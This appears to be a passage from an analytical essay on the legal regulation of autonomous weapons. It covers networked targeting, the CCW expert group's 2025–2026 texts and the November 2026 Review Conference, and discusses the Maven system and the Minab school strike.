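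The officer with ninety seconds for each building is a hard case for this approach. She formally meets its requirements, since she can reject a target, a court can identify her, and she is a moral agent. Longo adopts a stricter test from Sterz and colleagues (2024), under which effective oversight requires causal power, access to the relevant knowledge, self-control and fitting intentions. The officer fails this test because she does not know how old the data is. She risks becoming what M. C. Elish calls a "moral crumple zone", the person nearest the machine who takes the blame when a much larger system fails.

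Amoroso and Tamburrini can accept this and demand more of the human role, and their strict default suggests they would. But then a rule about human control also has to address the data, the screen and the officer's workload, so it regulates much the same things that Van Rompaey's network perspective covers.

### Parallel work in 2025 and 2026

Recent scholars have continued to widen the subject. *The Realities of Autonomous Weapons* (2025) includes work by Ernst, Suchman and Weber. Weber's chapter on future air combat systems uses a very broad unit of analysis, covering climate wars, carbon costs and rare earth elements. Conn and colleagues (2025) discussed external networks and interacting components, which are closer to Liu's concerns.

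According to the introduction to *The Realities of Autonomous Weapons*, weapons completely beyond human control remain largely a "conceptual possibility", and people use their imagination to fill the gaps left by vague terms. This supports Liu's distrust of the word "autonomous", but it weakens the case for the moratorium he proposes, because a moratorium on weapons that nobody has would be easy to sign and would change very little.

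Two papers from November 2026 are relevant to Liu's framings but do not cite him. In *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Lundgren and Wood start from a base definition close to the "select and engage" test and let drafters add modules to suit their purpose. These cover features including the level of autonomy, the functions a machine performs by itself and whether it targets people or objects. One covers weapons that operate in swarms, which may overwhelm a defence by numbers rather than precision.

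Lundgren and Wood also note that, on a systems view, a soldier could count as an autonomous weapon system. Modern armed forces describe themselves as a "system of systems", in which each part contributes to the effect of the whole, and a soldier is a part that can select and engage targets without further input. Lundgren and Wood avoid this odd result by restricting their definition to machine-based systems. Their example shows that a systems approach makes a poor definition, but Liu offers his as a way to find legal difficulties, and for that purpose it may be useful to consider soldiers and machines together.

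Their scheme has no module for a weapon's dependence on outside data, although they say the list is incomplete and a drafter could add one. They do recognise that the early steps in an attack are important. They think it relatively unproblematic for a machine to track a target that a human has identified. They worry more about a machine that finds the target and hands it over to a human, which is roughly what happened in the phone example. Sauer's focus on selection and engagement would give less attention to the step of finding the target.

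Longo comes closest to Liu's systems approach, though his subject is mainly civil rescue. A swarm of drones can behave in complex ways even though each drone follows fairly simple local rules. Longo distinguishes three levels: the operator's interface, the organisation around it, and the laws and shared assumptions about what a crisis is. He argues that problems such as responsibility gaps often arise at the "joints" between these levels. For example, a legal principle of human control may become a checklist in an organisation and then a prompt on the operator's screen. The operator remains formally responsible but may no longer have a practical chance to object.

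Longo uses the example of remote triage, in which drones help rescuers decide whom to treat first. In one experiment Longo cites, heart rate estimates from drone footage were off by 14.3 beats per minute overall and failed in a third of recordings. If the software turns such an estimate into a coloured category, the supervisor may never see how doubtful it is. Longo therefore assigns duties by role. Engineers must show uncertainty faithfully, operators must monitor the swarm and intervene when necessary, commanders must set acceptable risks, and managers must provide training and review.

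In the terms Liu borrowed from Peter Cane in 2012, these are mostly prospective responsibilities, which tell people what to do beforehand. They would probably prevent many deaths, but they do not settle who is to blame when everyone has done their duty and someone still dies. That question matters more to a court trying a war crime than to a rescue service.

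## The CCW talks and networked targeting from 2019 to 2026

In November 2019, five months after Liu's article appeared, the parties to the CCW endorsed eleven guiding principles on LAWS. Most repeated what states already accepted: IHL applies in full, humans remain responsible for decisions to use a weapon, and states should review new weapons. Under one principle, policymakers should not anthropomorphise the technology, a practice Van Rompaey also criticised that year. Under another, states should consider human responsibility across a weapon's whole life cycle, and so look at its designers as well as its operator. The principles were not binding and did not define an autonomous weapon.

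In 2023 the parties gave the GGE a more definite task, which was to formulate, by consensus, "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). This wording left open whether the instrument would be a treaty or a political declaration, so states could draft rules without agreeing to be bound by them. Under its Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, the group produced successive versions of a "rolling text", according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. In September 2025, 42 states, including France and Germany, declared the text a sufficient basis for negotiations, according to Article 36's *UK stays mute as France, Germany and 40 more states agree*. France and Germany had both preferred a non-binding declaration in 2018. A year after the 2025 statement,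 more than 70 states considered the text a sufficient basis for negotiations.

### Does the draft cover a network?

The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), dated 18 December, characterises a LAWS as a "functionally integrated combination" of at least one weapon with other technology. Together they must be able to identify a target, select it and engage it while no human operator intervenes in those tasks. The delegates agreed on this wording only provisionally and noted that they might later modify it or exclude certain types of system.

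The draft therefore covers more than a single machine. In the earlier example of network-centric warfare, a drone, a server, an officer and an aircraft share the work of a strike. If the aircraft is uncrewed and the server orders the attack without the officer, the remaining components together count as an autonomous weapon, even though none does by itself. In a briefing on an earlier version, the campaign group Article 36 (2025) warned that "an integrated combination" could imply that all the functions must be in one physical unit, when they may be dispersed. The word "functionally" helps address this concern, because components can be functionally integrated while hundreds of kilometres apart. According to a United Nations transcript, one delegation later suggested the plainer "operating together", which would cover a dispersed network at least as clearly.

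Diplomats thus arrived at something like a networks approach to the hardware. The rolling text cites no scholars and gives no sign that Liu influenced it. It also keeps the test he objected to, since it counts the combination as a LAWS only if no human intervenes in the three tasks. If the officer still has to approve each target, the draft does not cover the same network.

*Target Selection by Machines* (2026), a Lieber Institute post by the Exeter law professor Aurel Sari, distinguishes autonomous weapons from AI decision-support systems by whether the machine selects targets. Decision-support systems propose targets or actions to people, who make the formal decision. But selection has many steps. Under NATO's procedures, people decide which kinds of target to consider, locate candidates, test the intelligence, confirm that each candidate is a lawful objective, rank them, and positively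 identify the target just before the attack. Machines can do parts of several of these.

Sari argues that the legally decisive step is individuation, his term for confirming that a particular object is the one the attacker may lawfully hit. A commander may know that rocket launchers are military objectives, but someone or something still has to check that the object on the sensor is a launcher and not an ice-cream van. If a weapon selects its own target, the commander can't make that check at launch, because there is no particular target yet.

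In the invented strike on the family's home, the officer formally made the check. But Sari says the duty to verify a target also includes assessing how reliable the information is. On that view, approving a building without knowing how old the data is may already fail to meet IHL's requirements, if finding out was feasible. The law may therefore address networked targeting better than Liu suggested, at least where the missing information was available to somebody.

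In September 2026 the GGE put its characterisation in paragraph 25 of its final report. According to a United Nations transcript of the last day, In den Bosch recorded the group's understanding that the characterisation depends on what a system can do, regardless of the purpose it was designed for. It could therefore cover some systems that have an officer at the screen. If a targeting network can send coordinates straight to a missile, and the army can switch off the requirement for the officer's approval, the network arguably has the capability even while the requirement is on. In den Bosch did not discuss such a case, and governments that use these networks would probably resist the reading.

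He also explained that a weapon falls outside the characterisation if the people planning the attack have themselves determined a specific group of targets, such as a particular enemy formation, but not if they only name a category and let the system find members of it. It is hard to classify a case in which a program compiles a list of forty buildings and an officer approves it in an hour. The officer determines the targets in the sense that she could refuse them, but the program finds them.

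### The rules and the September cuts

Many of the rules in the December text address failures that Liu's framings highlight. States should train operators, give them understandable interfaces, and act against automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too much. They should limit how many engagements a LAWS can carry out by itself, and they may not use one if they cannot anticipate and limit its effects as IHL requires. They should also review modifications that significantly affect how it finds and attacks targets, which is close to what Liu asked for in 2012. But these rules apply only to LAWS, so the draft would not require an understandable interface for an officer who approves targets from a ranked list, even though she needs one just as much.

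The group weakened the text before adopting it. Prokerala's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026), which relays a Washington Post report, describes American and Russian diplomats spending nearly 15 hours revising it on the final day. They removed requirements that systems operate in a "predictable" and "reliable" manner and that users take ethics into account, as well as a provision for humans to review military targets identified by AI before an attack. The Post relied on documents and three people familiar with the closed meeting. Tan (2026) reports in *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款*, written for the Chinese news agency Xinhua, that the American and Russian delegations each had about ten lawyers working on the text and that smaller delegations could not keep up.

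The provision on human review was probably the closest the negotiators came to a rule for systems in which software finds targets and people approve them. The loss of "predictable" and "reliable" matters for weapons that select their own targets. Sari had argued that a commander can delegate part of the duty to verify only if it is possible to anticipate how the machine will perform it. Tan adds that the 2023 version of the Pentagon's directive contains provisions similar to those the negotiators deleted. In June 2026 President Trump ordered an update of that directive within 90 days, but the government had not published one by late September.

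According to a United Nations transcript, in den Bosch later told a preparatory meeting that the group had adopted the report by consensus on 4 September. Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) says the talks ended in the early hours of 5 September and calls the report "significantly watered down", although a record number of states now wanted to negotiate binding rules.

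### The Review Conference of November 2026

The CCW's Seventh Review Conference opened in Geneva on 16 November. Løvold (2026) reported in *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks* that Austria, Brazil, Mexico and four other states had proposed 25 days of negotiations in 2027, with a draft protocol due the same year. A protocol is a binding agreement attached to the convention, which already has five. Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador chairing the relevant committee, proposed a slower timetable of thirty days over two years, according to Løvold's (2026) *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*.

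Halfway through the conference, Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in favor of a legally binding instrument, in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. Edwards (2026) reports in *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots* that the campaign counted 130 supporting states worldwide, with only about a dozen opposed. The 130 must include states outside the CCW, which has 128 parties. The opponents included the United States, Russia and Israel.

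Russia blocked the agenda on the first day, and its objections to the rules of procedure forced the cancellation of some formal meetings. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the wording changed over the last night. Supporters of a treaty first accepted a "framework protocol", although nobody seemed to know what that term meant, then a plain protocol, and then an instrument with binding and non-binding elements. At about two in the morning they offered to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions". Both were gone by half past three, and the parties agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument".

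The parties have until 2028 to do this, and they left open whether the result will be legally binding. The conference's Swiss president, Julien Thöni, called the agreement a significant achievement, according to The Express Tribune's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026). In The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026), he says the next stage should work out which weapons IHL forbids and which it allows states to regulate. Ziegler's *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (2026) quotes the Swiss foreign ministry describing the outcome as a mandate to begin drafting. Løvold thinks the process lets Russia or the United States veto any later step towards binding rules.

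The change of verb matters less than the change of object. A UN committee with a Russian-sponsored mandate to "elaborate" a convention on cybercrime produced a treaty that the General Assembly adopted in December 2024. Unlike that committee, which knew it was writing a convention, the CCW parties know only that they are writing an instrument.

### Framing or state interests?

These talks lend some support to Hin-Yan Liu's diagnosis. Sari reports that the group spent two years debating whether "identify" belonged beside "select" and "engage". The group dropped the word in May 2025 and restored it that December, without settling what selecting a target involves. In October 2025 the Singapore-based analyst Mei Ching Liu (2025), in *International Regulation of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, named the definition of LAWS and the means of ensuring human control as key disagreements. Both concern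 how independent the weapon is of the human, the question Hin-Yan Liu thought had trapped lawyers.

By September the GGE had adopted a working characterisation by consensus, which the United States and Russia joined. In November the same states still could not agree to negotiate, so the disagreement over a definition did not cause the deadlock. Russia's head of delegation reportedly had no instructions to accept negotiations of any kind.

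Türkiye, for example, could accept the terms but not a treaty. On the last day of the September session, its delegate praised the elements as a significant achievement and said Türkiye was ready to join the consensus. She also insisted that the group's work should be neither a step towards a legally binding instrument nor the basis for one, and that references to human control created no new legal standard. A clearer concept of autonomy would not resolve this objection, because Türkiye objects to being legally bound.

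A different voting rule would probably have changed the result. If all 98 states in the campaign's count are parties, they make up more than three quarters of the membership, so a two-thirds majority rule would have given them a mandate to negotiate even if the talks were still framed around autonomy. States can also avoid the consensus rule by negotiating outside the forum, as they did for the treaties on landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. Løvold thinks supporters will now have to do the same. Such a treaty may lack the major military powers, so leaving the forum would solve the procedural problem without resolving the underlying conflict of interests.

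The autonomy framing better explains what a treaty would omit. Stop Killer Robots' director, Nicole van Rooijen, responded to the November outcome by warning that armed forces were already using "AI in the targeting cycle". The official September programme listed by UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, included a lunchtime side event with "Military AI Beyond Weapons" in its title. Even if the 98 states had won everything they asked for, a treaty based on the GGE's characterisation would not have covered most of the targeting cycle.

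### Maven and the school in Minab

Maven began in 2017 as a Pentagon project to find objects in drone footage with machine learning. The data-analysis company Palantir now supplies the system, which armed forces use to help identify targets. In *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, Newsweek reported in November 2026 that Maven had helped strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours during the US-Israeli war on Iran, which began on 28 February that year. The average of one target every 86 seconds shows the pace the whole organisation had to sustain, but not how long anyone spent on each target, because many people presumably worked on different targets at once.

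One strike in the war killed about 120 children at a school in Minab, in southern Iran. The cause is uncertain. Press reports citing US officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026). The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November. Maven was used in the campaign, but this doesn't prove that it proposed the school as a target.

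Maven reportedly ran Claude, Anthropic's AI model, at the time. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had in the Minab strike, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used...*. If a person approved the target, the strike falls outside the December characterisation, no matter how little time they had or how heavily they relied on the software. The exception would be a system able to complete the attack by itself, which in den Bosch's capability test might cover, but nothing in the public accounts shows that Maven was such a system.

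Investigators using Liu's networks approach would probably ask who held the outdated record, whether anyone had a newer one, and who received the warnings. Under the systems approach, they would probably ask whether the pace of the campaign left officers time to query a target.

A strike based on old information does not require AI, and neither approach is necessary to explain one. In 1999 American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three people, after intelligence officers misidentified the building and the databases meant to catch the error did not show the embassy's new address. The two approaches would not by themselves show what AI added in Minab, and would not determine whether anybody broke the law.

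The reported warnings matter mainly because they affect which kind of legal question Minab raises. If someone with authority over the strike knew the intelligence was doubtful and went ahead, Minab is a legal problem in Liu's sense, because a court could ask what that person knew and should have done. If the warnings never reached anyone who could act on them, and everyone in the chain reasonably relied on the information they had, Minab is closer to what he called a mystery. The Pentagon's unpublished findings may show which happened.
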